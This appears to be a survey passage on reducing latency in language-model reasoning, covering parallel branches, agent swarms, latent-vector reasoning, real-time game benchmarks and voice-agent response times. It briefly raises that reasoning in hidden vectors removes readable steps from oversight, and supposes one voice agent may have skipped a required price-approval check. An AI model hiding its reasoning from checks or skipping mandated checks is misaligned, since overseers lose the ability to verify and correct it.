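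### Parason: branches inside a chain of thought

A planner has to see the independent parts before any work starts, but in a long chain of thought they often appear only along the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters to open branches in the middle of its reasoning:

1. The model writes ordinary text until it reaches a point where it could work in parallel. There it writes a tag that opens a parallel region.
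2. It outlines each branch in a line or so and labels it as a sub-task or a trial.
3. The serving software reads the outlines and starts a separate worker for each branch. A worker can open further branches of its own.
4. When all the workers have finished, the software adds their text to the main reasoning, and the model continues from there.

A formal grammar defines where tags may appear, so the software can always tell where a branch begins and ends.

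Sub-tasks are parts that the answer needs, such as two distances in a geometry problem. Trials are competing attempts at the same thing. When asked to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, for example, a model may try 10 × (9 − 6) − 9, which gives 21, and (9 + 9) × (10 − 6), which gives 72, before it finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. Earlier systems mostly ran sub-tasks in parallel. Yet when the researchers classified the reasoning of nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up most of the parallelisable steps for every model, from 50.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. (For the commercial models, they had only summaries of the reasoning.)

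The boundary between the two labels is not sharp. In the paper's version of the 24 puzzle, three alternative routes are labeled as sub-tasks, though one was enough. Trials also don't end early, because the text of every attempt goes back into the main reasoning. The model therefore waits for the slowest attempt even after another has succeeded.

The model first learned the format from 964 example traces, then practised on about 53,000 problems with reinforcement learning. The reward for an attempt is

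$$R = -1 + 2c\left(1 - \alpha z_T + \beta_s z_s + \beta_t z_t + \min(\rho\,\eta,\ \rho_{\text{clip}})\right)$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *z_T* is the length of the longest path in tokens, measured in standard deviations from the average, and *z_s* and *z_t* measure the shares of tokens in sub-tasks and trials in the same way. *η* is the share of tokens off the longest path. The other symbols are weights, except for *ρ*_clip, which caps the last term. A wrong answer always scores −1, so the model can't earn anything by being fast and wrong.

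The table shows accuracy in per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The last two columns are averages that also include MATH-500. ThreadWeaver is an earlier parallel system of the same size.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Longest path (tokens) | All tokens ÷ longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadWeaver | 79.9 | 60.5 | 13,300 | 1.18 |
| Parason, examples only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 14,100 | 1.27 |
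| Strong trial reward, no length penalty | 78.2 | 68.9 | 15,700 | 1.71 |
| Strong trial reward, length penalty | 78.2 | 69.2 | 14,500 | 1.72 |
| Weak trial reward, length penalty | 76.9 | 66.6 | 13,200 | 1.46 |

The headline acceleration of about 1.7 times is the ratio in the last column. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty raised this ratio from 1.27 to 1.71, but the longest path also grew, from 14,100 tokens to 15,700. The ratio rose because the total grew much more, from about 18,000 tokens to 27,000. The extra work made the model more accurate but not faster. With the length penalty and a weak trial reward, the longest path was 6% shorter than after training on examples alone. It was about as short as ThreadWeaver's, although ThreadWeaver's ratio is much lower.

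The researchers also measured an average wait on the 2024 problems of 302 seconds with parallel branches and 445 without, a speed-up of about 1.5. The sequential times come to 13 or 14 milliseconds for every token the parallel model generated, so the baseline seems to be the same reasoning run one branch at a time. The speed-up would be smaller against a model that never wrote the additional branches. With parallel branches, each token on the longest path took 15 to 17 milliseconds, presumably because the branches share the hardware, so the measured speed-up falls short of 1.7.

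Parallel branches help most when time is short. With the longest path capped at 2,048 tokens, or about half a minute at these speeds, a version with a strong sub-task reward solved 34.7% of the 2024 problems, compared with 16.8% for the version trained only on examples. With a cap of 24,576 tokens, they solved 75.7% and 70.2%. These tests were all in mathematics, so they don't show whether a model would find useful branches in multi-hop questions about facts.

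### Agents that delegate

Searching the web and reading pages takes longer than writing a few sentences, so research agents have more to gain from working in parallel. In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) trained a large open-weight model to lead what they call an agent swarm. A main agent splits up the task, creates sub-agents with their own contexts and instructions, and combines their reports.

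The Kimi Team trained only the main agent with reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents fixed. This avoided the problem of deciding which sub-agents to reward, since a correct final answer doesn't show that each one did its part well. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes training the main agent and sub-agents together, with credit divided according to what each sub-agent's report contributed.

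The main agent tended to do everything itself, so the Kimi Team added a reward for creating sub-agents. That alone would encourage it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the team added a second reward that depended on whether the sub-agents finished their sub-tasks. Both extra rewards gradually shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result.

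Training also limited the number of critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\right)$$

Here *m_t* is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage *t*, and *s_{t,i}* is the number that sub-agent *i* takes. If the main agent uses one step to start three sub-agents that need 4, 5 and 12 steps, the stage counts as 13 steps. Adding a fourth sub-agent with 5 steps of new work leaves the count at 13, but splitting the 12-step job evenly between two sub-agents lowers it to 7. The measure only approximates time, because a slow web search counts the same as a quick calculation.

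On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts from the web, a single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach the same score. The swarm's advantage grew with the target score. Raising the target from 30% to 70% increased the single agent's time about fourfold, from 1.8 to over 7.0 on a relative scale, while the swarm's time rose from 0.6 to 1.6. The swarm also had a higher best score, 79.0% compared with 72.7%. WideSearch is close to an ideal case for parallel work because most cells in a table don't depend on one another.

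On BrowseComp, where the facts are hard to find and often depend on one another, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that cleared its history when it grew too long scored 74.9%, so most of the 17.8-point gain may come from keeping contexts short, which doesn't require parallel work.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as main agents on eight kinds of task, giving each the same pool of sub-agents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. On the wide-search task, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7%. Kimi's training may not have fitted the setup, because the benchmark supplied other models as sub-agents and barred the main agent from using tools. The result suggests that a model trained to delegate in one system may not do it well in another.

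Overall, these models were worse at combining the reports than at splitting the task or assigning the parts. This resembles the failures in which a model answers every sub-question correctly but still gets the final answer wrong. Combining the reports also comes last on the critical path, so adding sub-agents can't speed it up and may give the model more to read.

### Thinking while a tool runs

Even an agent that works alone has idle time, because it waits for the result of each tool call before it reasons again. *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this time without further training. As soon as the agent has decided what to do, four copies of the model start writing notes alongside it. One checks the assumptions behind the plan, one recalls constraints from earlier in the task, one prepares next steps for likely results, and one looks for alternatives in case the plan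 fails.

The tool's result can arrive at any moment, so each note makes a single point in at most 25 words. When the result arrives, the software stops all four copies, discards any unfinished notes and appends the finished ones to the result. The agent reads these notes before its next round of reasoning.

The researchers timed DeepSeek-V4-Flash on each of 50 software-repair tasks with and without the notes, under the same conditions. With the notes, the median time fell 10.9%, from 256.9 to 229.0 seconds. Most of the reduction came from the agent writing less, because the notes already contained some of the reasoning it would have written next, but it also needed fewer rounds.

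Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose significantly in two, by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points, and didn't change significantly in the other seven. Making the agent write a similar amount of extra reasoning in its main thread worked less well. On software repair with DeepSeek, this raised the number of tokens written in sequence from 23,800 to 54,500, and the agent solved 49.3% of tasks, compared with 52.0% with the notes.

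The short waits limit how much the notes can help. A tool call in the timed tasks took 1.27 seconds on average, and across all the experiments only 28.7% of rounds produced a finished note. When the agent waited for the copies to finish, it solved 56.7% of the tasks, but the tokens on its critical path rose from 20,300 to as many as 48,400. For multi-hop questions, the time available for writing notes would depend on the search engine. Based on the search times in *SpecHop* and the speed of DeepSeek's main thread, about 139 tokens a second, each copy could write about 60 tokens during a local search and 575 during a web search.

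The notes raised the API cost by 66% to 182%, mainly because each copy reads the whole history again. The increase can be very small in absolute terms. With DeepSeek, the cost of a task rose from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, in return for saving about 28 seconds. With Qwen3.6-Plus, it rose from 51 cents to $1.30. Keeping only the copy that looks for alternatives would limit the increase to between 16% and 36%.

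### LADDER: searching from an unfinished draft

All these methods still use models that write from left to right. When a multi-hop question requires retrieval, such a model can't search for Spielberg's birth date until it has written "Spielberg". A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once and keeps the predictions it gives a high probability. It repeats this for the remaining blanks until none are left. One pass can therefore fill in several tokens, and a rough draft of the whole answer exists from the first pass.

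*LADDER* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this draft to decide when to search. It has a prebuilt graph that links names to the documents that mention them. After each step, it fills the remaining blanks with the model's current best guesses and looks for names from the graph. If a new name appears, a small graph network ranks the documents again, starting from all the names found so far, and the top seven go into the prompt. Otherwise the model continues with the documents it has.

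For the *Jaws* question, the draft might contain "Steven Spielberg" as a guess while the birth date is still blank. The software can then fetch Spielberg's page before the model commits to the name. In tests on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, 88% of the names in the final answers appeared in the draft before the model settled on them, on average 5.7 to 9.6 steps earlier. A wrong guess can also trigger a search. If "George Lucas" appeared first, the name would stay among the starting points even after the model dropped it.

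The researchers compared the diffusion model, Dream-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, and trained both to write their reasoning in the same format. LADDER builds on the retrieval system GFM-RAG. Of the other systems, RAPTOR was the fastest and Youtu-GraphRAG was the most accurate. The figures are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Method | Model | Exact match (%) | Seconds |
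|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR, several rounds | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 | 6.75 |
| Youtu-GraphRAG, several rounds | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 12.71 |
| GFM-RAG, several rounds | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 8.26 |
| GFM-RAG, several rounds | Dream-7B | 39.6 | 11.30 |
| One search at the start | Dream-7B | 37.9 | 2.55 |
| LADDER | Dream-7B | 45.2 | 2.79 |

LADDER took 2.79 seconds, compared with 11.30 for the same diffusion model searching in several rounds, and raised exact match from 39.6% to 45.2%. It saved time by replacing up to five rounds of searching and writing with a single draft. The diffusion model alone does not explain the speed, since it was slower than Qwen when both worked in rounds. Compared with one search at the start, searching during drafting added 7.3 points and only 0.24 seconds, as the searches took place in just 15% of the steps.

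Some of the gain in accuracy over the 11.30-second baseline comes from the retriever, which the researchers had trained on unfinished drafts for LADDER but not for the baseline. The gain also varied by dataset, with exact match rising from 60.8% to 67.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only from 16.6% to 18.8% on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains.

Good documents also help the model finish sooner, because it becomes confident about more tokens per step. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it needed 41.7 steps with no documents, 15.2 with retrieved ones and 12.8 with the ideal ones. But randomly chosen documents also reduced this to 24.1, so a draft that settles quickly isn't necessarily correct.

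LADDER recognises only names that match an entry in its graph, so it misses pronouns, paraphrases and anything the documents don't mention. The results come from one small model and English questions. Still, for a fixed collection of documents, where someone can build the graph in advance, LADDER is the clearest case here of a multi-hop method becoming both faster and more accurate.

### Six vectors in place of written steps

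LADDER still produces a written chain of reasoning. In *Lapras*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove the written chain altogether. Instead of choosing a token and reading it back in, a Lapras model uses a small learned network, *π*, to convert its last layer's output *z_k* directly into the next input:

$$z_k = f\big(\text{question},\ \pi(z_1), \dots, \pi(z_{k-1})\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 6$$

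Here *f* is one pass through the model. After six such vectors, the model switches back to text and writes the answer.

Training uses the same network as both teacher and student. The teacher processes a written chain of thought before the answer, while the student produces the six vectors instead. Training pushes the student's internal state at the start of the answer towards the teacher's, so the student learns to reach a similar state without writing out the reasoning.

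Each vector takes one pass, like a token, so the saving comes from needing only six vectors. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, Lapras was 5.9 to 15.1 times as fast as a written chain of thought and took less than 8 milliseconds longer than a direct answer.

These tests used questions about sensor data, such as heart traces and sleep recordings, not multi-hop questions about text. Written reasoning does unusually badly on sensor data because it has to describe a signal in words, and later steps rely on that description. In one example, the model detected that a temperature was rising but not that the rise was temporary, and wrongly recommended switching on emergency backups. For three of the four models tested, a written chain gave lower average F1 scores than a direct answer. Lapras improved on the written chain by up to 10.8 points. Compared with direct answers, which are a fairer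 baseline, it gained between 4.8 and 10.0 points for three models and lost 0.5 for the smallest.

In principle, internal vectors could also help with two-hop questions, because feeding the last layer's output back to the first makes every layer available for the second lookup. But when Balesni and colleagues trained a model to form bridge entities internally, the skill did not carry over to new bridge entities. Chen and colleagues themselves note that earlier methods using internal vectors don't consistently match the accuracy of a written chain of thought.

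The vectors also hide the intermediate answers. If a written chain names George Lucas as the director of *Jaws*, a reader can spot the mistake, and a system like SearChain can correct it before it affects the birth date. With six vectors, the reader sees only a wrong date. Chen and colleagues show that the model's output layer can translate the vectors into readable text, which in their examples contains a description of the signal followed by conclusions about it. The translation could be done after the answer has appeared, so it need not add to the wait.

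But a few plausible examples don't show that the translated text reflects how the model reached its answer. Damaging a vector and checking whether the answer changes, as researchers do with written steps, would be better evidence than the translations. Until someone runs this test on text questions, reasoning in vectors is probably safest when a person or a program can check the answer without seeing the steps. Questions that need retrieval would still require some written text, because a search engine can't look up Spielberg's birth date from a vector that only the model can read.

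## Answering under a deadline

Parallel branches and shorter reasoning reduce the wait for a reasoned answer, but rarely make it as fast as a direct one. Whether the remaining wait is worthwhile depends on how the answer loses value over time. With a hard deadline, an answer keeps its full value until a set moment and is worthless afterwards. Someone who needs the birth date of the director of *Jaws* before a quiz buzzer sounds gains nothing by getting it early. In other cases the value falls gradually, as when a caller waiting on the line loses patience.

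### When reasoning is worth the wait

Suppose a direct answer takes 0.4 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a reasoned answer takes 3.8 seconds and is right 90% of the time. (The times come from the *Jaws* and *Alien* example, and the accuracies are invented.) A right answer is worth 1 at the start, and its value falls in a straight line to zero after *D* seconds. A wrong answer is worth nothing. The expected value of an answer that takes *t* seconds and is right with probability *p* is then

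$$V = p\left(1 - \frac{t}{D}\right)$$

| Value reaches zero after | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.540 | 0.045 |
| 10 seconds | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| 20 seconds | 0.588 | 0.729 |

With *r* for the reasoned answer and *d* for the direct one, the two are worth the same when

$$D = \frac{p_r t_r - p_d t_d}{p_r - p_d} = \frac{0.9 \times 3.8 - 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.9 - 0.6} = 10.6 \text{ seconds}$$

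This break-even point rises quickly as direct answers become more accurate. If the direct answer were right 80% of the time, reasoning would be the better choice only when the answer kept some value for more than 31 seconds.

The calculation also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the 10-second case, the direct answer leads by only 0.018 and is wrong four times as often, so the lead disappears if a wrong answer does harm equal to just 6% of the value of a right one.

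With a hard deadline, the reasoned answer is better whenever it arrives in time, whether the limit is 4 seconds or 40, but response times vary. If the questions answered late are no harder than the others, reasoning is better than answering directly as long as it finishes on time in more than two thirds of cases (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The average response time is a poor guide to how often that happens. In the timings by Wan and colleagues, self-ask averaged more than seven minutes per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, yet it would have met a one-minute deadline at least half the time.

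Software can also start the direct and reasoned answers at the same time and use the direct one if the reasoned one isn't ready by the deadline. This uses more computation, but if the reasoned answer is ready half the time, accuracy is 75% instead of 60%.

### Games that continue while the model thinks

Most tests of language models don't limit how long the model takes to answer. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that advance at a fixed interval whether or not the model has chosen a move. In Freeway, the model moves a player across lanes of traffic; in Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears; and in Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner. If the model hasn't chosen a move in time, the player keeps going in the same direction or, in Overcooked,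 stands still.

The games measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the speed of the hardware. The time per step ranged from 32,000 tokens down to 4,000. The researchers measured about 47 milliseconds per token on DeepSeek's commercial service, so even the shortest step would last about three minutes, which is far more time than a voice assistant has to respond.

Three kinds of agent played the games. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, and chose one move per step. The planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then wrote a series of moves. AgileThinker ran both models. The table shows average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, scaled so that 1 is the highest reward any agent earned and 0 is the lowest.

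| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Planning justifies the delay when the model has 16,000 tokens per step, but does more harm than good when it has 8,000. R1's plans failed because they were out of date. In one game of Snake, the snake moved while R1 was reasoning, then hit a wall because it followed a plan made for its earlier position.

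The reactive agent had enough time at every speed, but it did poorly on harder games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later.

AgileThinker avoids both problems by letting the fast model read the slow model's unfinished work. R1 reasons continuously about the position it last saw. Near the end of each step, V3 receives the current position and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses the move. In the Snake example, R1 had already identified the nearest food as a trap, so V3 steered elsewhere although R1 hadn't finished its plan. V3 needs enough time to use R1's reasoning, and it did best with about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

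A simpler method is to use only the reasoning model and cut it off when time runs out. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 scored 0.01, while V3 scored 0.39 without extended reasoning. R1 produced useful moves mainly when its reasoning fit within the limit, and cutting it off usually meant no move at all. Doubling the limit to 8,000 tokens raised its score to 0.29. The unfinished reasoning must have had some value, since AgileThinker makes good use of the same kind of text, but R1 had no reliable way to turn it into a decision.

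Telling the model its limit in advance doesn't solve this either. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a built-in setting to limit the length of its reasoning, but it often exceeded the limit. In Freeway, it scored 0.00 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.12 with reasoning switched off.

### Training with the clock running

These models had learned to reason in settings where nothing happens until they answer. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, under time pressure instead. They used Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing traffic, and three techniques:

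- The game continues during training while the model reasons, so slow reasoning has consequences.
- Each new position enters the model's context as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of a thought. In ordinary training, the model sees a new position only after it has moved.
- The pressure builds up gradually. Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step, and for the fastest games this shrinks by about a fifth at regular intervals until it reaches 50.

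At the 20 milliseconds per token assumed throughout, 50 tokens take one second, so these games are much closer to the pace of conversation. When the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, the trained model lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on new ones. A model trained in games that wait for a response lost at least 97%.

The next table shows how games ended on a Frogger task that none of the models had trained on. The capped model also trained under pressure, but with a fixed limit on its reasoning before each move.

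| Training | Won at 400 tokens per step (%) | Won at 50 (%) | Lost at 50 by moving too late (%) | Lost at 50 by a bad move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 49.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning capped at each step | 97.2 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| All three techniques | 94.6 | 69.3 | 19.0 | 11.7 |

The capped model was never late, but 50 tokens left it too little room to reason. The model trained with all three techniques could let a step pass when it was safe, and it made far fewer bad moves. The capped model's 97.2% at 400 tokens suggests that cutting reasoning short can work if the model has been trained to finish in time, which also helps explain R1's failure.

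Each technique helped at a different level of time pressure. On the practised Snake tasks at 200 tokens per step, reward rose from 0.16 to 0.56 when the game ran during training, and to 0.94 when the model also saw new positions as they occurred. The gradual schedule added nothing at 200 tokens per step. At 50, it raised reward from 0.60 to 0.85, the second-largest gain behind running the game during training.

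Schneider and colleagues also trained a model that made its moves without any reasoning. It kept up at every speed, but the models trained to reason under pressure did as well or better, even at 50 tokens per step. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, which treats reasoning as a fixed delay of 3.8 seconds. A model that can vary how long it reasons may use a few tokens when time is short and many when it isn't.

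AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison, averaging 18% of the possible reward on new tasks. It ran on a much smaller model and had at most 400 tokens per step, compared with at least 4,000 in the original games, so the fast thread probably had little reasoning to use.

### From moves to questions

Some of these lessons may not apply to answering questions. The birth date of the director of *Jaws* doesn't change while a model looks it up, so there is no outdated position to correct for, and the second training technique would help less. Missing one move in Snake may also do no harm because the player gets many more, whereas a model usually gets only one chance to answer a question.

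Neither study included sub-questions. With those, the usefulness of unfinished work varies with whether one sub-question depends on the answer to another. A model that runs out of time halfway through a list of ten directors' birth dates still has five useful dates, but halfway through the *Jaws* question it has only the name Steven Spielberg and no date. It could then give the date from memory, but the games don't test whether a model can learn when to stop searching and answer that way.

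A model can shorten its own reasoning, but it can't make a search engine respond faster. To use its remaining time well, it would need a rough estimate of how long the next search will take and a way to track time. In the games, each new position shows the model that time has passed, but when it answers a question, it gets no such signal unless the software adds one.

### How long people will wait

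Spoken conversation allows the least time. The pause between turns is usually well under a second. According to research cited in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), a delay begins to feel unnatural after 2 seconds, and one of more than 4 seconds can disrupt the conversation.

Current voice agents usually exceed the first limit and occasionally the second. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tests three agents on recordings of a truck operator haggling over freight rates and measures how long the caller would have waited for a proper reply. Pipecat and LiveKit are frameworks that connect separate programs for recognising speech, writing a reply and speaking it. GPT-Live is an OpenAI model that listens and speaks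 directly. Times are in seconds.

| Agent | Median | 95% of replies within | Median without a tool call | Median with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| LiveKit | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Live | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

A tool call, such as checking whether a price is acceptable, added about a second with every agent. If each lookup in a two-hop question added as much time, the reply would take roughly 4 seconds, not counting extra time for a slow web search.

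Published figures can make voice agents look faster than they are. OpenAI gives a response time of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, and the timestamps in the model's output match that figure. But the caller's median wait was three times as long, mostly because the network and OpenAI's service added about 1.4 seconds that the timestamps don't include.

The healthcare company Hippocratic AI sets an even tighter limit for the agents it provides to talk with patients by phone. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) at the company write that they want the agent to start speaking within about a second. Detecting the end of the patient's sentence and transcribing it takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, and producing the first sound takes another 0.1 to 0.2, so the language model has about 0.5 seconds to produce its first token. With the overhead assumed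 earlier, that leaves time for about ten tokens of written reasoning.

Mukherjee and colleagues call latency a safety constraint, because silence on the line can lose the patient's trust and hide signs that matter for a diagnosis. The paper is a vendor's account of its own product and includes no measurement of how much harm a slower reply would do. The calls concern matters such as appointments, test results and chronic conditions. In an emergency, a delay could injure someone, so both the time limit and the harm from a wrong answer might be very different.

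People are more patient when they read. An earlier study of web search, cited in *Wait for It* (2026), found that phone users tolerated about four times as much delay as desktop users, though their tolerance dropped sharply after 7 to 10 seconds.

For longer writing tasks, even a 20-second wait may do little harm. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked with GPT-4o on tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply to start. The length of the wait did not significantly affect how many prompts they wrote, and those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than those who waited longer (6.1).

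Since everyone used the same model, the slower replies were presumably no better. About a third of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A company could exploit this by slowing its product down, so user ratings are a poor way to judge whether extra reasoning has helped. Frustration was rare but more common with longer waits. The participants were paid to finish the tasks, so they had more reason to keep waiting than ordinary users do.

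### Choosing how much to reason

Many current services let the user or developer choose how long a model reasons. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this setting in GPT-5 on 2,931 questions of five kinds. Raising the effort from low to high increased the model's average accuracy from 51.7% to 54.0%, and the wait for its first token from 4.5 to 35.9 seconds.

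By the break-even formula, those 2.3 points are worth the wait only if the answer keeps some value for more than 12 minutes. High effort helped more on questions that require combining facts from several web pages, where accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.4%. If the waits on those questions were typical, the break-even point would be a little over 2 minutes. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.5% with high effort. These calculations use the time to the first token, so the true break-even points also depend on how long the rest of the answer takes.

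In the same tests, the 2025 voice systems that responded within a conversational pause, taking 1.5 seconds or less, were right at most about 10% of the time. OpenAI's voice model at the time, GPT-realtime, took 2.7 seconds and averaged 11.3%, with 0.8% on the multi-page web questions. It was a different model from GPT-5, so speed can't account for the whole difference in their scores. One open voice model has a mode for thinking before it speaks, which raised its response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds without making it more accurate.

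A fixed setting treats easy and hard questions alike. Routing chooses for each question instead. In the 10-second example, suppose a router could tell instantly which questions the direct answer would get right, and sent only the others for reasoning. If reasoning solves everything that direct answering does, the expected value is

$$0.6\left(1 - \frac{0.4}{10}\right) + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{3.8}{10}\right) = 0.762$$

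This is well above the 0.576 for always answering directly and the 0.558 for always reasoning. Real routers are less reliable. For example, the classifier Kim and colleagues trained sent almost every multi-hop question to the slowest method.

OpenAI's voice products combine routing with effort settings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model handles simple exchanges itself and passes questions that need a search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. It can keep talking while the stronger model works. Users set how much the stronger model reasons by choosing Instant, Medium or High. Developers can also choose the stronger model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests Luna for frequent, simple jobs such as scheduling, and GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems.

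Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a voice model can fill only a short wait by talking while a stronger model works. OpenAI therefore adjusted the reasoning effort, the length of outputs and the number of exchanges with tools to get results sooner. It also starts the stronger model when the conversation begins and has it process the context before the first hard question arrives.

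Routing can make a system look faster simply because the system does less. In the freight calls, all three agents had the same instructions and the same tools, including one that must approve a price before the agent offers it. GPT-Live used a tool in 33% of its replies and the other two agents in 65%, which is the main reason for GPT-Live's low median response time. Popoca Moran and colleagues didn't test how well the agents negotiated, so it isn't clear whether GPT-Live skipped checks it should have made.

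A routing rule works best when the system can recognise where errors are likely. Hippocratic AI's speech recogniser, for example, often confused short replies such as "no" and "now". The company added a second check that runs only when the transcript is a single word. The check takes 0.1 seconds and cut errors on these replies from 2.4% to 0.2%. For riskier steps, the system can verify its reasoning before it acts, which makes sense when a mistake would do more harm than a delay.

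### Answering first and correcting later

A system can avoid routing by giving the direct answer immediately and replacing it if the reasoned answer differs. In the 10-second example, this is also worth 0.762, as long as the user loses nothing by switching to the second answer. The system doesn't need to know in advance which questions are hard, but it has to reason through all of them.

Most deployed versions of this idea first say something less committal than an answer. Okafuji (2026), in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, tested a robot that gives directions in a shopping mall. As soon as the robot could predict what a visitor wanted, it prepared a short opening remark to say while it worked out the full reply. Visitors heard a response sooner than when the robot stayed silent. A stock filler phrase came even sooner, but left a longer gap before the real answer.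 GPT-Live also uses fillers, and in the freight calls it said one, such as "mm" or "let me check", before a quarter of its replies.

Other systems reason aloud while they work out the answer. In tests on spoken mathematics questions in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026), a model that finished reasoning before it spoke left 12.8 seconds of silence. Reasoning aloud filled most of that time, although a few questions still left a noticeable gap. The user does not get the answer any earlier, but can hear that the system is working on it.

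*Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025) describes a model that can start answering at once and keep reasoning as it speaks. This removed the initial wait but made the model slightly less accurate than versions that reasoned first.

An early answer might need correcting, unlike a preface or a filler. On a screen, the new answer can replace the old one, but as Lin and colleagues point out, a system can't take back what it has said aloud. A voice assistant that gives the wrong birth date has to tell the listener that the date was wrong, and by then the listener may have written it down or hung up. How people react when an assistant changes its answer after a few seconds seems to be an open question.
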